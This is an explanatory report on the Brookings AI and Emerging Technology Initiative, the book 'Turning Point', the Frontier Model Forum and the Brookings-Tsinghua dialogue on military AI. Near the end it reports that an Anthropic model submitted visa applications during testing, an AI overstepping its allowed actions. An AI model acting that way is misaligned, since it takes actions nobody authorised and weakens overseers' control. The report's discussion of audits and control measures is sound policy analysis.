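# Brookings and AI policy: the AIET initiative, "Turning Point" and the dialogue with Tsinghua

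## The Brookings AI initiative and its directors

The Brookings Institution is a think tank in Washington, D.C., an organization that studies public policy and tries to persuade the people who make it. Think tanks can't pass laws or run agencies, so they work through publications, meetings, testimony and private briefings, and they often hire former officials who know how government makes decisions. Brookings (2025) says its purpose is to give decisionmakers nonpartisan research and policy strategies.

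In 2018, Brookings made artificial intelligence (AI) a priority for the whole institution and set up the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET). Its unofficial talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security began in October 2019, and its book *Turning Point*, by Darrell West and John Allen, came out in 2020. West was then head of Governance Studies, the Brookings research program on politics and government. Allen was president of Brookings, which had hired him as a senior fellow and promoted him to president in late 2017. He is a retired four-star Marine general who had led US and NATO forces in Afghanistan.

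Allen resigned on June 12, 2022, during a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar, and denied any wrongdoing through a spokesman, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Brookings president resigns amid FBI foreign lobbying inquiry* (2022). The Justice Department dropped the inquiry in January 2023, as Suderman and Mustian (2023) reported in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says*. Allen's lawyer announced there would be no charges, and a law enforcement official confirmed the decision to the Associated Press.

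### How the initiative works

Brookings divides its research among programs and centers, each with its own staff and subject, and AI cuts across nearly all of them. An economist studying automation, a China specialist studying chip exports and an education scholar studying classroom software could easily miss each other's work. Brookings lists seven centers that are deeply engaged in AI research, and their subjects include technology innovation, market regulation, education, sustainable development, African growth, security strategy and China. AIET coordinates their work, does some research of its own and convenes meetings with people from companies, government and civil society.

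AIET's directors have also held posts in Brookings' research programs. Chris Meserole, its director until 2023, was a fellow in Foreign Policy. Elham Tabassi, the director since 2025, is a senior fellow in Global Economy and Development.

*A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, a Brookings series that ran from 2018 to 2019, is a good example of the early output. Scholars from across the institution each examined how AI was affecting their own field. Topics included the risk in algorithms that decide where to place school pupils, and automation's much greater effect on some regions than others. This approach makes sensible use of an institution full of specialists, since an education scholar already knows how schools place pupils and only has to learn the algorithm. It is less suited to pressing a single proposal on a single agency, so the influence of such a series is hard to trace.

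In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), West and Allen surveyed AI's uses sector by sector, discussed problems in its development and recommended ways to get the benefits while protecting human values. They returned to these topics in a book two years later.

AIET also tried to reach readers outside policy circles. On a Brookings podcast, Meserole, then still deputy director, presented a publishing platform called TechStream. In *Introducing TechStream*, Brookings described it as a place for technologists, policymakers, academics and civil society to discuss the downstream effects of new technology.

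The current program's stated aims are more ambitious. Its research themes include transparency and accountability, AI's effect on labor markets, and rules that work across borders. Brookings also describes two newer projects. TechPolicy Bridge brings together people from technology and policy who would not ordinarily meet. An "AI capability hub" is meant to give scholars access to AI tools and a new group of data scientists, on the theory that people who use the technology will write better policy about it.

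Brookings claims that this research is already "informing decisions in boardrooms and capitals worldwide", but gives no example with the claim. A persuasive example would be a specific rule, budget line or company practice that someone changed after reading the work and probably would not have changed otherwise. AIET has many publications and well-attended meetings, which show that it is active but not that it has influenced decisions.

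### Money and independence

Brookings names no funders in its description of AIET, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI companies help pay for the initiative. Their funding would matter because AIET recommends how governments should treat AI companies.

Brookings attaches a short notice on independence to its publications, including *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). In it, Brookings acknowledges a wide range of donors and attributes the opinions in each work to its authors alone. An AIET paper therefore commits only the people who signed it, and Brookings has no house position on AI that its scholars must follow. But the notice does not cover what donors may ask for, or which subjects get studied because somebody offered to pay for them.

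Allen's resignation had raised questions about Brookings' foreign funding. The Los Angeles Times reported that Qatar had long been a major financial backer of Brookings, although Allen decided in 2019 to accept no new donations from the country. On the day he left, Brookings called the "integrity and objectivity" of its scholarship its principal assets. The reporting on the case does not connect Qatari money with AIET.

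### Chris Meserole and the Frontier Model Forum

Meserole came to Brookings in 2015 as a pre-doctoral fellow, with two graduate degrees from Yale in divinity and theology, and finished a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2017. His technical interests included interpretable machine learning, which aims to build models whose reasoning a person can follow. According to the CV Brookings posted in 2021, he was AIET's deputy director from 2019 to 2020 and became its director of research and policy in 2020. He later directed the whole initiative until he left in 2023. Jessica Brandt, who worked on foreign interference and disinformation, was policy director, according to Brookings' *Jessica Brandt*.

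Much of Meserole's own research concerned digital authoritarianism, in which repressive governments use digital technology to watch, censor and manipulate people. *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), which he wrote with Alina Polyakova, argued that China and Russia had each developed a model that other governments could copy. China's model relied on advanced surveillance and censorship, while Russia's made more use of disinformation and intimidation and was cheaper and cruder, which made it easier for poor states to adopt. Polyakova and Meserole wanted the United States and Europe to respond with a democratic model of their own.

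He also worked on how technology companies should deal with terrorists on their platforms, and co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The two lines of work are in tension, because a system that finds extremist videos can also find dissidents, and a government that wants to find dissidents will say it is looking for extremists. The RESOLVE Network, a research group on violent extremism, listed the authoritarian use of AI "under the pretext of 'countering extremism'" among Meserole's concerns. In July 2020 he testified at a hearing of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom about technological surveillance of religion in China.

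By 2023 Meserole's attention had moved to the safety of the most capable AI models. He had also organized unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security, with an emphasis on safety and testing. *Chris Meserole*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, describes his focus as standards and best practices for AI safety, above all for advanced models whose range of abilities is still unknown. He has said publicly that standards have to start from better evaluation. Engineers writing a safety standard for a bridge already know what it is for and how it fails, but developers of a new general-purpose model may not know what it can do until they have tested it. They therefore need a method of testing before they can write useful rules about the results.

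On October 25, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced Meserole as the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded that year to develop shared safety practices. The joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), quoted him on the need "to better understand how to safely develop and evaluate" powerful models. By 2024 Amazon and Meta had joined, bringing the Forum to six members, according to BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*.

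The Frontier Model Forum aims to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. For membership, it defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore be up to about a year behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum chose this looser definition so that more firms could contribute.

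In the 2023 announcement, the four companies and their philanthropic partners pledged over $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A footnote added that the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new evaluations and new methods of red teaming, which the Forum defined as structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, was to administer the grants with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

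The companies also promised a procedure for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities they found in their models, although competitors do not normally share the faults in their products. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to exchange such information, and later that year it published technical reports on how developers assess and contain dangerous capabilities.

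An obvious objection is that the companies that build the most powerful models fund the Forum through membership fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees Meserole. The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. It therefore has little reason to recommend a practice that would be expensive for its members or delay their products, and its three mandates give it no power over a member that ignores its advice.

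The Forum answers that the expertise is inside the companies. Outsiders cannot easily write good practice for systems they have never trained or had to secure, and the Forum presents its members' technical and operational knowledge as what it can offer everyone else. It also states that it does not lobby. *Meet Chris Meserole* quotes executives of the four founding companies in support. Brad Smith of Microsoft said that companies creating AI have a responsibility to keep it safe and under human control. Anna Makanju of OpenAI went a little further and wrote that achieving the benefits of advanced AI "requires oversight and governance", but she did not specify who should provide them.

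This is a good argument for including the companies, but a weaker one for giving them every seat on the board. The rule against lobbying removes one worry, that safety advice might disguise a campaign against regulation, but it binds only the Forum, and members can still lobby on their own. The outside experts on the Safety Fund's committee advise on grants and have no say over what the companies release. In 2023 the founders also promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, but the Forum's current summary of its governance lists the executive director and the operating board, but no advisory board. So the Forum is best understood as a useful place for competitors to agree on methods and warn each other of dangers, though somebody else still has to check them.

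The appointment is evidence that AIET's director had standing with the companies, but much weaker evidence that AIET's research had changed what they did. They hired someone with a certain set of skills, some of which he had acquired elsewhere.

### Elham Tabassi and the turn to measurement

AIET continued to publish after Meserole left. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists work from October 2024 to January 2025 by Joshua Meltzer and Paul Triolo, Valerie Wirtschafter, a team led by Molly Kinder, and others. On January 30, 2025, Brookings announced that Elham Tabassi would be the new director, but did not name a predecessor. She started on March 10, more than sixteen months after the Forum announced Meserole's appointment.

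Tabassi is an electrical engineer who spent over 25 years in the civil service, most of it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. She joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist and became its chief AI advisor. Her inventions there include an algorithm that rates the quality of fingerprint images. It is now a global standard, so different police forces can agree on whether a print is good enough to use. She was also the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance to help organizations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

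The program reflects Tabassi's background. Meserole's work at Brookings had started from security and the abuse of technology by states. Under Tabassi, the program starts from the premise that policy suffers because there are no agreed methods for testing AI systems before release and monitoring them afterward. Its main project on this theme is a joint one with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, on how to evaluate AI agents. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation* says agents are commonly defined as models that take in their surroundings, set and update goals, make plans and act on them through software tools.

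Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An examiner can grade a chatbot's answer to a question, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent may also succeed at a task one day and fail at the same task the next. Suppose an agent books business travel correctly nine times in ten. That score doesn't show whether it fails at random, which a second check might catch, or fails every time a trip crosses the date line, which would make it useless to some customers and fine for others.

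The partners held their first workshop at Brookings in October 2025, with more than forty participants. Tabassi and colleagues published the results the following April. The group preferred to describe systems by how much they do unsupervised and how far they learn and pursue goals, rather than settle on a definition of "agent" that would soon be out of date. The group also criticized current testing practices. Test questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Developers also tune their systems to well-known tests, and they can often get a better result by letting a system compute for longer, which makes a score hard to interpret unless the computing cost is reported with it.

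The proposed remedies come largely from older sciences. Psychologists and medical researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or pain, and they check whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether its results predict anything outside the laboratory. Tabassi and colleagues want tests of agents to meet the same standards, and they also want trials in realistic workplaces and continued monitoring once a system is in use. They acknowledge that such testing is expensive and doubt that charitable grants can support independent evaluators for long.

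The joint program also has more concrete aims, including standard benchmarks, open-source evaluation tools and better records of what an agent does. These records could include the agent's written working notes and a log of every tool it calls, so that an investigator can reconstruct a failure. Brookings argues for this work on commercial as well as regulatory grounds. A hospital or bank will hesitate to hand over its records to a system whose mistakes it cannot predict, so poor measurement holds back adoption.

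Brookings bases the project on the premise that any system of accountability, liability or oversight depends on reliable ways of finding out what AI systems can do. This is partly right, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities without a test for them. But courts have often assigned liability for harms that nobody could measure beforehand, and a legislature can require companies to report accidents or keep records while the science is still immature. Better tests would improve those rules. Waiting for the tests before writing the rules would itself be a policy choice that favors companies already releasing products.

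The work has also been slow. The account of the workshop was published six months afterward and is mostly a list of research that needs to be done. The partners planned further workshops at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2026 and at Berkeley that fall. If the benchmarks and tools follow, an agency or a company could adopt them, and AIET could then point to something it had changed. NIST's framework, which is similar guidance, became widely used, though Tabassi wrote it with the backing of a federal agency.

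Tabassi was still director in June 2026, according to *Elham Tabassi*, her Brookings staff profile. On April 15 of that year, she opened *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), a Brookings event on the AI Index, Stanford University's compilation of data on AI. She sits on the index's steering committee.

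## What "Turning Point" argued and how it has held up

Brookings Institution Press published *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020) on July 28, 2020. West and Allen argue that it is too late to debate whether to have AI, because people already use it throughout the economy. They write that AI can help or harm depending on what governments and companies do, and that near-term decisions could settle which. At an August webinar, *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (Brookings, 2020), West called public policy "the crucial variable".

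*Turning Point* was optimistic that people would stay in charge through laws, lawsuits, companies' own rules and public pressure. Its first chapter ends with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and notes that the astronaut Dave switched it off. This is an odd example to offer as reassurance, because HAL had already killed the rest of the crew.

### What the authors meant by AI

In that first chapter, West and Allen (2020), in *What Is AI?*, borrow a definition from two engineers, Shukla Shubhendu and Jaiswal Vijay. On this definition, AI means machines that react to stimulation much as people traditionally have, where people are understood as able to reflect, judge and form intentions. The authors name three features that separate such machines from mechanical devices and ordinary software:

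- Intentionality means that a system acts on live information instead of giving a fixed response. A trading program, for example, spots a small difference in stock prices and buys.
- Intelligence means finding patterns in data and using them to decide something, such as which pupil goes to which school.
- Adaptability means adjusting as conditions change. A driverless car can learn about a pothole from another car that has just hit it.

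The school example supports one of the chapter's better points, that programmers increasingly have to settle policy disputes without any training in doing so. Parents and officials disagree about whether children should attend the nearest school or whether a city should mix pupils from segregated neighborhoods, and programmers have to choose how much weight the software gives each aim.

The definition is loose. "Intentionality" suggests a machine with purposes of its own, yet the examples in "Turning Point" include a sensor that adjusts the heating when a room is empty. In the July 2020 Brookings podcast *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?*, Benjamin Wittes asked West whether AI was distinct enough from older computing to organize policy around. West defined it more plainly as automated software that learns from data, text or images and makes intelligent decisions on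 that basis. This definition is easier to use because it excludes a heating sensor that follows one fixed rule and doesn't learn.

### Biased software and faster wars

The middle of the book has a chapter each on health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and defense. Each explains how people use AI in that field, what they might gain, what could go wrong and how to deal with it.

The first is facial recognition. Most systems compare a face with images in a database, and developers train them on photographs. If most of the photographs show white people, the software learns to recognize white faces well and others poorly. West and Allen cite a NIST study in which algorithms misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, and made more errors with women than with men. On the Brookings podcast, West proposed making the training data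 more representative.

That would help with missing faces, but bias has other causes. Wittes objected that programmers can also build their own prejudices into a system's judgments. The authors agreed that the problem was wider and gave the example of lending, where an algorithm can discriminate by using substitutes for the facts it may not consider. Aaron Klein, a Brookings scholar cited in the book, noted that banks may not consider marital status, but an algorithm can estimate the odds of a divorce from hotel, gift and restaurant bills. Data on more customers would only make that estimate more accurate. Police records have a similar fault, since making them more complete would not correct for unfair arrests. For these cases the authors wanted to extend anti-discrimination rules to digital business and bring in outside auditors.

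More accurate facial recognition also doesn't help people who don't want cameras to identify them at all. "Turning Point" discusses a Brookings survey in which 42 percent of Americans thought the technology violated personal privacy.

Allen contributed most to the defense case. He separates the use of force from everything else the armed forces do, and sees little controversy about using AI for the latter. For example, an aircraft can detect a failing part in flight and signal ahead, so that the mechanics have the spare part and the right manual pages ready when it lands.

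Allen's main idea on the use of force is "hyperwar", combat so fast that waiting for a person to decide puts a side at a disadvantage. He explains it with the OODA loop, a military model in which commanders observe, orient, decide and act, then start again. The side that completes the loop faster usually wins, often regardless of the size of its forces. AI can speed up the first two steps by sifting intelligence, then discard irrelevant information and offer the commander a workable plan. In the last step, it may control the weapons. Allen wanted the military to choose officers early in their careers and train them to be comfortable accepting such plans faster than in any earlier war.

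Allen did not think an AI-enabled weapons system was fit to make the final decision to kill. Under the law of war, a commander must judge whether force is necessary, tell combatants from civilians (distinction) and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality). "We are nowhere near an algorithm that can do that," he said at the Brookings webinar. He also expected that many opponents would not bother to keep a person in the process.

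These positions are hard to combine. If an officer has trained for years to accept a machine's plans quickly and has only seconds to approve one, human control is mostly nominal. Allen hoped to resolve this through negotiation, with the United States agreeing on limits with China and Russia, as governments with very different values had done on chemical weapons. That year he wrote an essay on the subject with the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying.

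### The recommendations and where they came from

In chapter 8, on ethical safeguards, the authors want companies to hire ethicists, adopt a code of ethics, train their staff, offer redress to customers and set up internal boards to review AI products before release. They also want programmers to annotate their code with their major decisions and the reasons for them, so that investigators can trace a harm to its cause.

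Chapter 9, on responsible AI, is addressed mainly to government. Thomas Hemphill summarized it at length in a 2021 review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The authors asked policymakers to:

- write "horizontal" rules that apply to every industry and "vertical" rules for problems peculiar to one;
- carry out formal assessments of AI's likely effects;
- restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress abolished it in 1995, and create advisory boards at federal agencies;
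- define when companies are to blame for harm, and reconsider the legal immunity of digital platforms;
- enforce existing laws on privacy, competition and discrimination, and use independent audits to reduce bias;
- go beyond privacy rules that depend on notice and consent, and regulate how companies share data;
- support insurance against AI risks, and penalize malicious uses;
- build a national research "cloud" to give academics computing power, and pay attention to internet access, worker training and the diversity of the technology workforce;
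- improve human oversight and control of AI systems, and build a community of democracies that use AI responsibly.

Much of this grew out of West and Allen's April 2018 report, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, which had already used the same definition, the same three features, the idea of hyperwar and several of the same examples. The report made nine recommendations, including human oversight, penalties for malicious use and action on bias. Both men promoted these themes immediately. West testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee the day after the report came out (West, *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth*, 2018), and in June each moderated a panel at a Brookings event (Brookings, *The Dawn of a New Era*, 2018).

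The authors had changed their minds about regulation. In 2018 they warned governments not to "crack open the 'black boxes'" of particular algorithms, and complained that Europe's data rules put its own companies at a significant disadvantage. Two years later, "Turning Point" called for annotated code, audit trails, impact assessments and tighter privacy rules. It also advised technology enthusiasts to drop the "outmoded mantra that regulation destroys innovation", a line Andy Fitch quoted in an interview about the book.

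### What the reviewers said

Hemphill thought the book comprehensive and well researched, and wanted legislators and companies to consider its recommendations. His main complaint was that West and Allen described public hostility to technology without discussing the industry's economic and political power. He asked whether Americans trust technology companies to put the right people on ethics boards, and whether executives would treat a board's findings as anything more than advice.

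The complaint about power is a little unfair, since "Turning Point" describes large technology companies in its first chapter as "proto-states" whose engineers make decisions that affect how democracy functions, with little detailed oversight. Hemphill's criticism of the boards is stronger, because a company that appoints its own reviewers can ignore them. West's comments to Fitch, which were not a reply to the review, don't settle the matter. He called the hiring of ethicists "a very positive sign" and said that the market power of the leading online retailers required a national conversation and regulatory reform.

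Pedro Robles and Daniel Mallinson, who reviewed the book in 2023 for *Science & Technology Studies*, praised its range but found its regulatory recommendations limited in depth. They noted that *Turning Point* says governments must balance innovation against regulation but does not explain how. West had partly answered this when he told Fitch that the rule should match the problem, with a general law for privacy and a narrow one for a difficulty found only in hospitals. A legislator could use this principle to decide how widely a rule should apply, but not how strict to make it.

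Robles and Mallinson also thought criminal justice deserved its own chapter. West himself called it the worst example of unethical AI he had seen, so its omission from the list of sectors is strange.

### Three recommendations in 2026

Outside audits have made the most visible progress. On December 3, 2026, members of the Trump administration's AI task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all of which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the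 same date.

This resembles the book's combination of outside audits and internal review boards, though West and Allen wanted auditors chiefly to look for bias, and the new auditors are to monitor safety. There is no sign that the companies or the White House got the idea from the book. The commitments also raise Hemphill's question about authority, because each company hires its own auditor. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings scholar and former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had made a similar objection in October in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

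The government has moved more than once to get expert advice on AI. In 2018 West and Allen backed a bill for a federal advisory committee, but wanted it to report in 180 days instead of 540. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Department to set up a similar committee. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

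"Turning Point" got its faster timetable, but from a task force that answers to the president. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, such a task force can't give legislators an independent opinion of the president's own AI policy.

The record on human control is more worrying. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while it was being tested (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The incident prompted the task force's first action. In December, the six companies promised controls meant to stop models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so companies and government now accept that they need better mechanisms of control, as *Turning Point* had recommended.

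Annotated code, the mechanism "Turning Point" favors most, would not have helped much, because it explains choices that a programmer made and wrote down. A modern AI model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numerical values that the computer adjusts during training and that no programmer chose individually. This was already true of the deep learning systems that West and Allen describe in their first chapter.

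### What a book about sectors missed

West and Allen mostly pictured AI as a collection of specialized tools, with one program reading X-rays and another steering a car. That was a fair description in 2020, and it suited a book with a chapter for each industry. A single general-purpose model can tutor a student, answer a medical question and write software. A health regulator can test a diagnostic tool on diagnoses, but it is much less clear who should test a general-purpose model, and on what.

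Agents make this harder because they take actions as well as answer questions. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, describes how such systems strain existing models of governance. The visa applications, for example, had nothing to do with health care, education, transportation, e-commerce or defense, and they happened during testing, so a review board that met just before release would have met too late.

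At the Brookings webinar, West said the proposed impact statements would cover publicly financed AI that affects very large numbers of people. That would leave out most of the leading models, which are privately financed. The horizontal rules have held up better, because a law on privacy or liability can apply to a model whatever its customers use it for.

The authors were also too hopeful about Congress. They predicted at the webinar that a national privacy law would pass if Democrats won the presidency and both chambers in 2020. Democrats won all three, but the Congress elected that year did not pass one.

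Their biggest misjudgment was about timing. On the Brookings podcast they called fears of malevolent robots "vastly overblown" and thought it would be generations before anyone had to worry. Six years later, the leading companies were promising the White House that they would put controls on unexpected behavior by their models. Such behavior is far from a robot uprising, but it is the kind of problem they had expected to be generations away.

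West's recent writing mostly continues the book's subjects. *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* lists articles from 2025 on workers who lose their jobs to AI, driverless cars and a coming public backlash, along with newer topics such as AI companions. In July 2026 Brookings published an article on data centers by West and Nicol Turner Lee, who state in the title that moratoriums "are not a substitute for oversight". This fits the book's general preference for regulating a technology over stopping it.

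West has changed most in how much attention he gives to catastrophe. In 2020 he and Allen treated the loss of human control mainly as a fear that Hollywood encouraged. By September 2026 he was discussing policies to prevent it. That month he hosted a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Wheeler and Bill Galston. He and Tabassi also contributed to a collection by Klein, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*.

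## How the dialogue with Tsinghua works and what its members agreed

When "Turning Point" came out, Allen was already discussing limits on military AI with Chinese experts. The meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua are a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials from two countries talk without representing their governments. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I.

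The main attraction of a Track II meeting is that nobody there can commit a government to anything. R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions and rely on outside experts for some of the thinking. The drawback is that either government can ignore whatever the experts agree.

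### Hosts, money and meetings

Brookings' Foreign Policy program organizes the American side of the dialogue. Its partner is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded CISS in November 2018. Allen and Fu helped lead the first rounds. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, later headed the US delegation, and Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' China center, is another leading member. Their Chinese counterparts include Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, and Sun Chenghao, a fellow there.

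Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue while he was at AIET. Hass introduced him as "one of the key drivers" behind it at a January 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Meserole gave two reasons for wanting the dialogue. People in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, and he feared that each country would arm in response to the other until they stumbled into a war neither wanted. He also believed that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two rival powers and then spread, and that norms on AI might do the same.

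Others at the webinar remembered differently how the project began. Xiao recalled that Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, traced the project to his own conversation with "a very senior leader". These accounts are compatible, but Meserole was clearly one of several founders.

Minderoo, an Australian charity, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, have funded the talks. Kahl said at the webinar that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. Forrest has his own cause, reducing civilian deaths, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens". In September 2025 his foundation invited members of the project to a roundtable on military AI with government representatives, according to CISS (2025).

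The first three rounds each lasted a day and took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. The ninth round took place in Munich on February 18, 2024. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. More than forty people attended the fourteenth, again in Munich, according to CISS (2026). The two institutions held a smaller meeting in Geneva that June, and CISS's *Events* page lists further talks in New York in September.

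At first the teams kept everything confidential, publishing nothing for fourteen months. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, built enough trust to sustain the group through the online rounds. He also valued the memos each team wrote for the other before the early meetings, especially those on how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese rivals don't understand these failures and will rush unsafe weapons into service, they have a reason to cut corners too. A competent Chinese memo on the subject weakens that reason, but only for people who hear about it, and the discussions were secret.

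The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford began with simple hypotheticals and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese play on the same side. She writes her scenarios so that nobody can tell which country made the mistake. The games have covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. Both teams have supplied scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side considered most dangerous.

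### How unofficial each side is

Both teams include former officials or military officers. Kahl was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, Allen is a retired general, and Hass worked in government, including on a state visit by Xi Jinping. Besides Fu, the Chinese side has included two retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists them along with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Outsiders can't check whether the unnamed members are as unofficial as the rest.

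The two institutions differ more than the members' résumés do. CISS says on its website that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads the CISS management committee. According to CISS's *Support Us*, the center relies mainly on donations and also invites commissioned research. When its delegation was in Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador briefed the members on the government's positions (CISS, 2026).

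*Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, describes Chinese foreign-policy organizations that look academic or non-governmental as fronts for the party-state.

That is too broad to settle the question for CISS, but the American members do seem freer to criticize their own side. On the 2026 podcast, Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks "shambolic". Xiao, in the collection that CISS published in June 2026, asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and made no such request of Beijing. So the Chinese team's views are best read as a guide to what the Chinese government might accept, which is probably more useful to an American planner than the private opinions of independent professors.

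### What Fu and Allen reported

The first public account came from Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, a pair of essays that appeared that December. Allen listed four subjects of discussion:

- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons systems need new limits on what they may attack, or zones where nobody may use them.
- Proportionality and human oversight: how to stop such systems from escalating a conflict by accident.
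- Off-limits data: whether to restrict the data that developers use to train weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's. A rival who tampered with the data might cause a system to mistake a hospital for a barracks.
- Norms: what part the United States and China should play in developing international rules.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons systems should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, which requires training developers as well as operators and holding both accountable for the results. They also agreed that the systems should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the two sides should hold more talks.

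This was a modest result, even for three days of meetings. The law of war already requires distinction and proportionality, each country can decide for itself how much control is "appropriate", and the last point is an agreement to meet again. The most interesting point is developers' responsibility, because an engineer could then share the blame with the officer who gave the order. The essays report no agreement on which targets or data should be off limits.

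Fu also described a Chinese proposal to grade weapons by their autonomy. The five levels were semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated, much like the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Negotiators could attach a rule to each level, such as requiring a person to approve every shot from a highly automated weapon. But Fu gave no test for telling one level from the next, and it isn't obvious how "semi-automated" differs from "partially automated". A software update could also move a weapon up a level without changing anything an inspector could see.

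In their essays, Fu and Allen both said the governments should talk to each other directly, but they differed in emphasis. Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was unachievable and militarization was "all but inevitable", so she looked for rules in the UN Charter and the law of war. She also wanted standards for the quality of training data. Allen worried more about timing, because armed forces will be reluctant to give up AI weapons once they have paid for them and built their plans around them. He wanted the two countries to agree before then on norms and on confidence-building measures, such as notifications or a hotline, which lower the risk of two rivals misreading each other.

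Fu ended by listing China's recent diplomatic proposals and assuring readers that China was ready to cooperate. Her last paragraphs could have come from her former ministry. Allen mentioned no American initiative, and his essay reads as a complaint to both governments.

The members later agreed on something more definite than "appropriate" oversight. In Brookings' April 2024 statement, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American organizers reported a shared understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November.

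### Two glossaries instead of one

The members often could not be sure they meant the same thing by the same words, so they formed a working group on terminology. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. At the ninth round they discussed the first six, including autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction. Each team then wrote its own half of the glossary. Brookings published the American half in August 2024 and has since added terms on AI risk.

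The teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than writing a single joint text. Xiao cited a precedent for a joint text, the common glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, but those were governments, and they had needed ten years. A group of scholars cannot change what the Pentagon or the Chinese military means by a word. A compromise definition would describe neither government's policy and could hide a disagreement until a crisis exposed it.

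This method works only if the governments have published something. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had released policies on military AI, while members were still waiting for similar public statements from China. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) therefore mixes official texts with academic ones. It compiles its entry on "intelligent weapons" from the views of Chinese scholars over the previous twenty years.

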